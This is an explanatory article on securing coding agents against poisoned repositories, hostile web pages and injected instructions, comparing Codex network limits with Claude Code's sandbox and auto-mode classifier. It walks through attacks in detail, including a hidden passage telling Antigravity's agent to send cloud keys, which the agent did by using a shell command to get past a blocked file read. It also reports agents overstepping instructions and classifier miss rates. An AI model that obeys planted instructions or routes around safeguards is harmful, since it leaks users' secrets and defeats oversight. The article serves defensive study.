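The agents were good at recognizing wrong names but seldom questioned where a package came from. Many companies run private package servers and tell developers to use them, so an extra server looks like routine configuration. Opus often named the published vulnerability after installing the old version. That warning is still useful if the flaw is dormant, but it comes too late if a package runs harmful code during installation.

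The results also depended on the harness. Opus caught the server on the local machine in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs with Copilot's command-line agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside server in all ten runs with Copilot, but in none with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a pause that Claude Code makes before running a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's built-in instructions.

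They also wrote an automatic check for Claude Code that examines a package's name, source and version before installation. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios tested and wrongly flagged only five of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. The detection rate is high partly because they designed the check for those same scenarios. A check like this takes very little autonomy away from the agent, but it would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the harmful step was a script in the project itself.

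### How the user's request changes the risk

A poisoned repository can be more or less dangerous depending on what the developer asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added hidden code to 20 real open-source projects to send a planted secret to a test server. They then ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on these projects 1,920 times, letting it act without approval, and counted an attack as successful if the secret reached the server.

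| Request | Location of the hidden code | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | Build configuration | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% |

By these figures, running the tests was 5.3 times as risky as fixing a bug, although the largest difference reported in the paper's abstract is 4.5-fold. An agent that runs the whole test suite will probably execute the poisoned file, while one that fixes a bug reads and edits selected files and may never execute it.

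In a closer comparison of the first two tasks, the agents also warned the user less often during testing (8% of runs) than during installation (31%). Even when an agent read the poisoned file, 51% of the attacks succeeded during testing, compared with 26% during installation. In the project axios, for example, an agent asked to install the software inspected the build configuration and reported a suspicious command. When asked to run the tests, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test setup and ran it. The researchers hid the code in different files for the two tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

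The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very terse requests led to somewhat fewer successful attacks, apparently because the agent did less work. In one project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands when given a fuller request. When given a terse one, it made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands, neither of which reached the poisoned test. Security rules made the agent warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had started running.

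### An attacker who can try again

Zhu and colleagues prepared their payloads in advance and did not adapt them to the agent. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tests a poisoned repository against the target agent and revises it after failures. This attacker eventually succeeded in 65% of cases against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 73% against Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, 74% against OpenClaw with GLM-5.2, and 75% against DeepSeek's agent with V4-Flash.

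Success also varied with the attacker's goal. Attempts to plant a backdoor succeeded in 96% of cases, attempts to alter security-related data in 79%, and attempts to steal data or delete files in just over half. Yang and colleagues suggest that theft is harder to hide because the code has to contact an outside server. All these rates allow for repeated attempts, about five per repository for backdoors and eight for theft, so they do not measure the chance that a single random attack succeeds.

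The researchers used the 384 successful repositories as a benchmark to test other combinations of harness and model. Changing the model within the same harness moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around the same model moved it by at most nine. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the four models compared this way, at 28% to 29% in every harness. The researchers therefore advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing a harness for its features.

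This may be consistent with Bagmar and Saraf's finding that changing the harness could turn reliable detection into frequent failure. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, one harness did better on some attacks and worse on others. Yang and colleagues averaged over many repositories, so opposite effects like these could have canceled out. A developer who wants protection against a particular attack can't rely on the average alone.

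### Instruction files that ask for weaker code

A poisoned repository can also do harm without any command being run, by leading the agent to write insecure software. In GitInject, an outsider's instruction file led review agents to overlook a flaw. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether a similar file could make agents write flawed code on a developer's machine.

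The researchers used 36 programming tasks in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can easily create a vulnerability. Claude Code ran with Sonnet 5.5, and another agent, OpenCode, ran with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent completed the tasks without an instruction file and with each of two malicious ones. Both malicious files presented removing defensive checks as good engineering practice, one moderately and the other forcefully. They then tested the resulting code for both security and normal function.

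The malicious files changed the share of secure results by between -8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The researchers also compared 204 pairs of results for the same task, one with a malicious file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one of the two results was secure. It was the result with the file in 15 pairs and the result without it in the other 15, which is consistent with chance. But each agent completed each task only once per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

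The agents differed more clearly in what they told the developer. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out safety checks because of the file's instructions, and warned that malformed input could still cause an error. OpenCode usually mentioned the file only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. It identified the file as an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. Recognizing the attack did not reliably protect the code. Compared with the run without a file, the code was less secure in three of the 18 sessions and more secure in two.

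### Checking an unfamiliar project

A developer should check the project folder before starting an agent in it, because starting the agent may run code. If the project arrived as an archive or through a shared drive, Heaton recommends reading its Git configuration file first, or cloning the project from its original source. He also advises updating the agent and switching off core.fsmonitor for all projects, a setting few small teams would miss. A clone can still contain the settings that Datadog Security Labs and SafeDep describe, so it makes sense to look for files that start programs when an editor or agent opens the folder.

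The next things to read are the setup scripts and the dependency list. Warning signs include a step that downloads text and runs it, an unfamiliar package server, and a slightly wrong package name. A repository's popularity offers limited reassurance. Zhu and colleagues point out that attackers have used fake stars to promote malicious repositories and have taken over maintainers' accounts to poison trusted ones.

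An agent can help with the reading as long as it can't run commands at that stage. The request should be specific. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests with Codex, the most detailed security prompt raised detection of a hidden package server from 0% to 93%, but it did not improve detection of vulnerable versions, which it did not mention. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the researchers asked for a security review. Asking before the installation would be safer, although they did not test that order.

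Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the developer everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts fetch. This would have exposed the crucial line in Axiom's script, and a developer who finds such a line in an unknown project has good reason to stop. Inspecting the fetched text gives weaker protection, because the attacker can change it between the inspection and the run.

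An agent barred from installing or testing anything would not have run Axiom's script. It could still explain the code and propose untested changes, but it could not get the project running, as the developer had asked. None of these experiments measured how much useful work this restriction would prevent.

The ban also does not protect a developer who then follows the setup notes by hand. Running the setup in a sandbox or on a disposable machine without secrets would keep the agent more useful than the ban does. The whole agent has to run inside that environment, because the Git flaws let commands run outside the agents' own sandboxes. If the environment had also blocked unfamiliar outgoing connections, Axiom's script could still have run, but the reverse shell could not have reached the attacker's server.

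## OpenAI's Codex: web search, shell access and limits on the network

Blocking unfamiliar connections would have cut off the attacker in 0DIN's demonstration. But it also keeps coding agents from looking things up, which they do often because libraries change and the explanation of an error message may be only a month old. Since launching Codex in May 2025, OpenAI has revised several times how much of the internet the agent can reach while it works.

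### From a search result to a command

Suppose a build fails with an unfamiliar error. The agent searches for the error message, opens a page and finds a suggested fix, which may be a command to run, a package to install or a link to a script. The agent's next tool call then includes text from that page. If the page recommends a package, the agent puts its name in an install command, and the package's installation script runs with the agent's privileges. If the page links to a script, the agent may download and run whatever is at that address.

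A web page's author can supply text that the model enters in the shell, even though the page can't run a command by itself. The text need not be addressed to the agent. As with Axiom's setup notes, a plausible answer that names a harmful package may be enough, because it looks like the fix the developer asked for.

OpenAI acknowledged this risk in a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explains that web search and network calls on users' own computers can expose Codex to hostile text in websites, documentation and search results. It lists leaked code, a backdoor in the user's software and deleted data as possible harms.

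### A poisoned guide for Google Antigravity

In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor showed how a web page could lead to stolen keys in Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user who wants to connect an application to an Oracle accounting product gives Google's Gemini model a link to a guide found online.

A passage halfway through the guide was in one-point type, too small for most readers to notice. It described a nonexistent tool that would help the user visualize the project, and it told agents to give the tool some code samples and the user's Amazon cloud keys.

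Gemini collected the code and tried to open the file that held the keys. Antigravity blocked this because, by default, its agent can't read files that Git is set to ignore, where developers commonly keep secrets. Gemini then printed the same file with a shell command, which worked because the restriction covered the editor's file-reading tools but not the shell. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer settings format for Codex that avoids this gap, because its file rules apply to the commands that Codex runs.

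Gemini next built a web address containing the code and the keys. The address belonged to webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and view the requests it receives. Gemini told a second agent, which operates a browser, to open the address. Antigravity limits that browser to sites on an allowlist, but Google had put webhook.site on the default list. The browser made the request, and the keys appeared in the attacker's log.

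Nobody had to approve these steps. PromptArmor had used Antigravity's recommended settings for new users, which let the agent decide when to ask for a review. The attack also required the user to turn on the browser tools, although PromptArmor reported three other ways to get data out without them. A user who was watching could have stopped the theft, but Antigravity is designed to run several agents in the background. PromptArmor did not report how often the attack worked.

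At the time, Google responded mainly by warning people. Antigravity shows new users a notice about data exfiltration. PromptArmor took this as evidence that Google already knew of the risk, and published without reporting the attack first. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) pointed to a Google page that listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues. Google was working to fix them and would not pay rewards for new reports. A week earlier, another researcher had described a leak through images in Antigravity's chat and said that Google had classified it as intended behavior.

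Willison also wondered whether a download command in the shell would have worked as well as the browser. If so, removing webhook.site from the browser's allowlist would not have stopped the attack, just as blocking the file-reading tools did not protect the file. He advised developers to give coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, to limit the damage from a stolen key.

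Google later added a sandbox that can limit the network access of Antigravity's shell commands. When the developer DeepakNess described it, it was off by default and available only on Macs. But limiting the shell's network access does not stop data from leaking by other routes. In 0DIN's *faking the pipeline data exfiltration in google antigravity*, the attacker hid instructions in a web page's title, and the agent leaked a key by displaying in the chat an image whose address contained the key. CyberScoop reported a separate flaw, since patched, that let attackers run code even in the editor's Secure Mode.

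### How Codex got internet access

Codex launched in May 2025 with a much stricter rule that gave the model no internet access. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published at the launch, describes a cloud service that ran each task in its own container. The container had internet access while it copied the user's repository and installed the dependencies, and lost that access before the model took control.

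OpenAI expected that an agent without a network connection couldn't come across a malicious web page. It also expected that if the agent got a malicious instruction from somewhere else, it couldn't send data to an outside server or damage a remote database. OpenAI recognized that instructions could still arrive in the repository, its dependencies or the environment the user had set up.

The rule lasted less than three weeks. On June 3, OpenAI let users turn on internet access for cloud tasks but left it off by default, which Willison considered sensible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that users had told the company they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. It gives the example of a dependency that the user forgot to include during setup, which an offline agent can't install.

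In *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that the setting had disappeared from their accounts, and one called Codex "pretty useless" without internet access. These few complaints do not show how many tasks fail offline, and neither of OpenAI's 2025 cards includes a figure for this.

On users' own computers, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with the network off, but it can search the web through a separate tool. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* records that in January 2026 the company added a search mode that uses only stored results, as a safer alternative to live requests. The same month, OpenAI turned on web search by default for local tasks, using the stored results.

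Both versions still keep the network off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts in the cloud run with internet access and the agent then works offline. Any secrets the user has configured are available only to the setup scripts, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. The Chinese edition of the cloud guide, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, gave the same network defaults in September 2026. On a user's computer, Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network, while stored search works without it.

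Turning on network access has different effects in the cloud and local versions. A cloud user can start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset called Common dependencies, or allow every site. A local user who changes only the basic network setting gets unrestricted access, and must turn on a separate filter before any list of domains takes effect. Someone used to the cloud version could easily miss this. In the newer settings format, which was in beta in July 2026, Codex blocks all domains if the user has not allowed any.

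Codex also has a full-access mode that removes the sandbox and approval prompts and switches search to live pages. Developers sometimes run this mode inside their own container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### What each limit stops

Turning off network access blocks more incoming text and outgoing data than any other network setting. Commands can't fetch a page or upload a file, even if an attacker has completely misled the model. But the agent still reads what is already in the project, and its finished work still goes to the user. If instructions in a dependency's README lead Codex to weaken a login check, the user receives the weakened code with the rest of the change. On a local machine, search results can also reach the model while its commands are offline. The setting also doesn't cover external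 tools that the user has connected.

Allowing network access only during setup makes offline work practical in the cloud. The model is not running yet, so a web page can't mislead it. But package installation scripts run during setup, when the network is on and the user's secrets are present, so a poisoned dependency like NVIDIA's could do more damage at this stage than later.

Timing would also matter for 0DIN's repository. The lookup that fetched the attacker's command should fail if Codex ran Axiom's initialization command after setup, but it could succeed if the user had included the initialization command in the setup script.

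Users also have to know in advance what to install. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, another forum thread, one user found that the install command had to go in the setup script. Another user tried this and still got errors from one package, which were hard to investigate without an interactive terminal.

A **domain allowlist** reduces both incoming text and outgoing data but stops neither completely. The agent can't read unlisted sites or send data to them, so an attacker can't use a server on an unlisted domain. But the Common dependencies preset allows 71 domains, including GitHub, GitLab, SourceForge and the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Anyone can publish on these sites, so an agent confined to the preset can still read issues and install packages written by strangers. Trail of Bits exploited the same weakness in Copilot's firewall.

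Removing such sites would defeat the purpose of the preset, because developers need them to download dependencies. But a list grants access to a whole domain, while the risk depends on who wrote the page or package.

Attackers can also extract data through a trustworthy site on the list of allowed domains. Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which a malicious email led it to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images to load from docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form that saves data contained in the address of a request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. Codex's preset includes google.com, and OpenAI's guide does not specify whether this covers services such as Forms.

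GitHub chose a more permissive default for Copilot's cloud agent. According to GitHub's *customize the agent firewall*, a recommended allowlist is on from the start so that the agent can download dependencies. A new Copilot user should therefore see fewer failed installations than a new Codex user, but more exposure to strangers' packages. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request it is creating.

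The local version of Codex has more precise rules. A user can allow one exact address or a group of related ones, and a ban overrides a permission. The rules also cover programs that a command starts, so an installation script can't avoid them by making its own connection. By default, Codex blocks addresses on private networks, which helps keep a hijacked command away from a company's internal servers. An attacker may try to get around this block with a public domain name that points to a private address. Codex checks for this, but OpenAI warns that the check is incomplete and advises users who are worried about hostile DNS to add a filter outside Codex.

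**Limits on request types.** Cloud users can restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web requests ordinarily used to retrieve information. This blocks POST and the other types that submit or change something. Codex can still take in hostile text, because reading a page requires only a GET request. The setting does stop ordinary uploads, including the one in OpenAI's example of an issue with instructions to run a script that leaks data.

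An agent can still put data in the address of a page it requests, and both the Antigravity and Superhuman thefts worked this way. The limit is most useful together with a domain allowlist, because the attacker then needs a listed site that records the data. The limit also blocks legitimate actions, such as publishing a package or posting a comment.

Encryption makes the limit harder to enforce, because a filter can't see the type of an encrypted request. According to the README for Codex's local filter, *network proxy*, the filter in its limited mode has to decrypt a connection to check the request type, and it blocks any connection it doesn't decrypt.

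**Stored search results.** When Codex searches this way, it receives text from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of contacting the site. An attacker therefore can't publish a page and have Codex read it a minute later, or change what Codex reads while it is working. But an indexed page can still be malicious, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for at least a year, so a page's age is little evidence that it is safe.

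Stored search should also block one way for private data to leak. Codex does not contact the site, so the site's owner does not receive a request that might contain private data. But the index may lack recent changes to a page, which could include the explanation for a build that has just broken. Turning search off removes this source of hostile text, but also any useful information it might have provided.

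By default, Codex running locally uses stored web search results and runs shell commands offline. This setup lets in some hostile text and relies mainly on the offline shell to keep data from leaving. An injected instruction can still lead Codex to request network access, and the outcome then depends on whether the user approves.

### Updating a library under three settings

In a hypothetical case, a user asks Codex in the cloud to switch a program to the new version of the outside library it uses to draw charts, and to get the tests to pass. The library's maintainers have renamed several functions and moved the documentation to a new website, which includes a guide to the changes. The program's repository is private, and something Codex reads contains an attacker's instruction to steal the source code. OpenAI's documented settings would lead to roughly the following results.

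| Setting | What the agent can finish | What a person must supply | What an injected instruction could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Edits and tests based on the installed library | The new version, the packages it needs and a copy of the guide | Files in the container and the finished change |
| Common dependencies, with GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | Edits, tests, missing packages and research on listed sites | Permission to reach the new documentation site | The same files, strangers' packages and any listed site that records requests |
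| Open | The whole task, including research on any public site | The request and a final review | The same files and any server on the internet |

If Codex is offline, the user first writes a setup script that installs the new version of the library. Codex can then look up the new function names in the library's code, change the program and run the tests. It needs the guide to the new version more when a function has kept its name but behaves differently, because the old code may still run and the tests may not reveal the mistake. A careful user would therefore save a copy of the guide in the repository. If the new version needs a package that the script left out, Codex has to report the problem, and the user must edit the script and start again.

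The attacker's instruction could still be in the library's README or in the saved guide. Codex might follow it and collect the source code, but no command could send the code away. The attacker could do more by telling Codex to add a backdoor, which the user would have to notice when reviewing the change.

With the Common dependencies preset, Codex can install the missing package and read the library's release notes on GitHub. It can't open the guide until the user adds the new website to the list of allowed domains. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. Codex might also find a GitHub comment in which a stranger recommends a package that makes old code work with the new version. Installing that package would run the stranger's code in the container. That code could not contact a server outside the list, but it could try to upload the project's source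 code to a listed site where the attacker could retrieve it.

With open network access, Codex can find the guide at its new address, follow its links and try a workaround from somebody's blog. The user doesn't have to prepare anything, but the attacker's instruction can be on any of those pages, and a command can send the source code to any server. An attacker might also use the container to attack other people. OpenAI launched Codex without network access and mentioned that this prevented denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic.

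Even then, the container isolates Codex from the user's computer, and the configured secrets are removed before the agent starts. A user who runs Codex locally with open network access would also expose any private files and keys that the agent's commands can read.

For this update, working offline takes only a short setup script and a saved page, because the user knows beforehand what Codex will need. Working offline is much harder for someone investigating an unexplained crash, who can't predict which pages or packages will matter. The user can start with a small allowlist and add to it, but a person has to step in each time Codex needs a blocked site. Another option is to reproduce the crash in a small example that contains no private code or secrets. Codex can investigate the example with open network access, and the user can check the fix before having Codex apply it offline to the real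 program. A malicious page could still lead Codex to a bad fix, but Codex would have no private code to leak while reading it.

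## Claude Code: approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic approval

Claude Code launched without the kind of sandbox that Codex uses on a developer's computer, and relied on approval prompts alone. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025. In March 2026 it added auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks commands in the user's place. Developers can still use any of the three, and can combine the sandbox with either kind of approval.

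### What a person sees before approving

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer sees the proposed command and can allow it once, allow it in future without being asked again, or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of several agents and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Previews of the resulting changes appear mostly for file edits.

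*How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that Anthropic thought developers could handle approval prompts because the average Claude Code user can read shell commands and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. But within weeks of the launch, the company saw approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they answered more of them.

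Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that approval prompts also prevent developers from starting a large task and walking away.

### Why attention fades

In early 2026, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or Claude's plans may be wrong more often.

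Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

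The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic had a product to promote. The decline over a session is more convincing than the overall rate, because the stakes were equally low throughout. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier that reads text, and the experiment did not cover commands that look routine.

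Similarly, participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that, past some point, asking for approval more often makes an agent less safe. It compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent, one that asks a person about five actions and another that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless prompt, the second person is clicking out of habit and approves a harmful request too.

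Many developers skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every command for a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. It is therefore usually fairer to compare sandboxes and automatic approval with a tired reviewer, or no reviewer, than with a careful one.

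### When a familiar command hides what it runs

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without its effects on files. For example, a command to run a project's Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

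*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses make, a common build program that takes its instructions from a project file called the Makefile. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard make command. The user sees the same approval prompt whether the Makefile's cleaning step deletes only the build folder or deletes the source code and the project's entire history.

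The initialization command in 0DIN's repository had the same problem. A developer could have opened the script before approving the command, but a script can call another script or a compiled program that few people could inspect. If the developer has to trace every command this way, the agent saves little time.

### Two boundaries that depend on each other

A sandbox doesn't require anyone to know in advance what a command will do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. Anthropic does not report how many employees or sessions it counted, or what they were working on, so other teams may see a different reduction. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

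The sandbox combines filesystem isolation and network isolation. Filesystem isolation limits which files a command can read or change. By default, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Network isolation blocks direct internet access, so a command must connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections only to permitted domains. The list of permitted domains starts empty. The operating system enforces both limits on the command and every process it starts, so a `make` command that tried to delete files elsewhere on the disk would fail even if it looked harmless.

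The sandbox has to restrict both file access and network access. A command that can read private keys and contact any server can steal the keys even if it cannot change files. If a command has no network access but can write anywhere, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with a full connection. The sandbox also protects certain files inside the project folder, including the settings from which Claude Code loads permissions and code, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

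At launch, Anthropic wrote that the sandbox would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection, but it now warns in its documentation that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary. Like the Codex sandbox, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and tools the user has connected run with the user's full access. The sandbox also does not prevent a hijacked agent from writing a flaw into the project itself.

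The sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has set Claude Code to exit in that case. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

### Where secrets should sit

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack in which the user passes the attacker's text to Claude Code. The researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the user's Amazon cloud keys and send them to an outside address. The employee started Claude Code with the prompt. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs.

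This was a direct injection, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's request would not have flagged the theft, because the request included it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can dependably prevent such attacks. If the agent can't read a key, it can't send it to anyone, and a limit on outgoing connections blocks the upload regardless of who asked for it.

By default, sandboxed commands can't write outside the permitted folders, but they can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect, so the user has to name each file or environment variable. The user can deny access to a credential, but commands that legitimately need it will then fail.

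The alternative is to mask the secret. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to hosts the user has approved. A test can then log in to a service without the agent or the test holding the password. But the proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. On a Mac, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not credential files, which it blocks completely.

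Claude Code's cloud version keeps Git credentials outside the sandbox. The agent's Git program logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the request, for instance that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed branch, and then adds the real token. As in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a hijacked agent can't steal the token but can still misuse the access that the proxy allows.

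### More freedom inside, less outside

Inside the sandbox, Claude can edit, build and test for long periods without asking for approval, but the restrictions interfere with some ordinary development work. Docker, which many teams use to run databases and other services in containers, is incompatible with the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved host, because they don't use the proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't directly reach a server the developer has already started on the same machine. The JavaScript test runner Jest may hang unless Claude turns off one of its helper programs.

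When a command fails for such a reason, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode this brings back the approval prompt, and in auto mode the classifier decides. A developer can also permanently exempt certain commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the developer's full access. A strict setting blocks the retries, which gives firmer protection, but the developer then has to exempt any command that can't run in the sandbox or run it by hand.

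The autonomy the sandbox adds therefore depends on the project. An agent working on a self-contained library can do nearly all its work inside the sandbox, but if an application relies on several containers and a shared database, the agent may have to leave the sandbox for every full test. The remaining approval prompts are then for the commands with the most access.

### Auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation as of early December, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code since version 2.1.283. Someone who installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings will therefore normally have a classifier but no sandbox, whereas Codex sandboxes local commands by default.

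Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two checks. In the first, a probe scans incoming text from web pages, files and command output for attempts to take over the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning, but Claude still receives the text.

The second check is on actions. Claude Code allows file reads and most edits inside the project without review, and sends nearly everything else, including shell commands, to the classifier. A fast first stage outputs a one-word verdict and blocks uncertain cases. If it blocks an action, a second stage re-evaluates that action with written reasoning. Anthropic uses two stages because written reasoning on every command would be slow and expensive.

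The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents Claude's arguments for a bad action, or text on a hostile web page, from reaching the classifier directly. If instructions on a page lead Claude to upload a file of secrets, the classifier receives the upload call but no user message requesting it. But it can't check where Claude got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel. Claude Code now also gives the classifier the project's CLAUDE.md file, which a stranger may have written if the repository was cloned.

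When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a notice and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the error rates measure

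Anthropic published three error rates for the complete classifier in March 2026.

| Material tested | Number of actions | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

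The second stage made the system practical, because the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

The 17% rate represents about nine mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize overwriting its history. These cases involved an overeager agent, not one under an attacker's control. The artificial data thefts are closer to prompt injection, but they tested the classifier on prepared actions and did not measure how often hostile text could lead Claude to attempt such thefts.

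Anthropic has since switched the classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more information about where data is going. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research, these and other changes lowered the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts at indirect injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models rather than auto mode.

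Independent researchers got much worse results on less clear-cut tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 128 jobs such as deleting old files or restarting services. Some requests didn't specify whose files or services the agent could touch. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 that were permitted (37%). Comparable checkers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of the excessive actions. Claude Code's classifier was also inconsistent, wrongly approving ten and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the researchers submitted them two more times.

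These rates are partly a product of the test, because the classifier had to enforce rules that nobody had given it. Of the 143 excessive actions by the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool output. The researchers then added a sentence stating the missing limits, such as allowing the agent to delete only one person's files in the development area. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's wrong approvals fell from 67% to 8% and its wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the added sentence, none proposed an excessive action.

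A user can easily apply this finding by stating what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. The classifier treats these limits as reasons to block actions that would violate them. But it rereads the limits from the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message that states them when it condenses a long session. A permanent rule in the settings avoids this problem.

Clear limits don't help if the harm is in code that the command calls. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, damage occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment and shows another model what changed before deciding whether to allow it. Damage fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2%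 of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The agent was a GLM model and the classifier an OpenAI model, so the figures do not measure Claude Code with Anthropic's models, but the comparison is still informative because both approaches used the same models. The researchers did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

Both sandboxes and classifiers have had flaws, including some in boundaries that Anthropic built itself.

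### Installing dependencies and running tests

Suppose a developer clones a stranger's web application and asks Claude Code to install its dependencies and run the tests. The application's dependency list names all the packages, and the tests need a database in a Docker container. Anthropic's documented settings suggest roughly the following results.

| Setting | Interruptions | Work blocked | Damage still possible |
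|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no sandbox | At least one each for the installation, the database and the tests | Only what the developer refuses | Anything the developer's account can do |
| Manual mode, with sandboxed commands approved automatically | One for the package registry, and one for each command that must leave the sandbox | The database and tests that use it, unless they run outside | Changes to the project, and leaks of readable secrets through permitted sites |
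| Auto mode, no sandbox | Usually none | An occasional harmless command | Anything the account can do, if the classifier allows the command |
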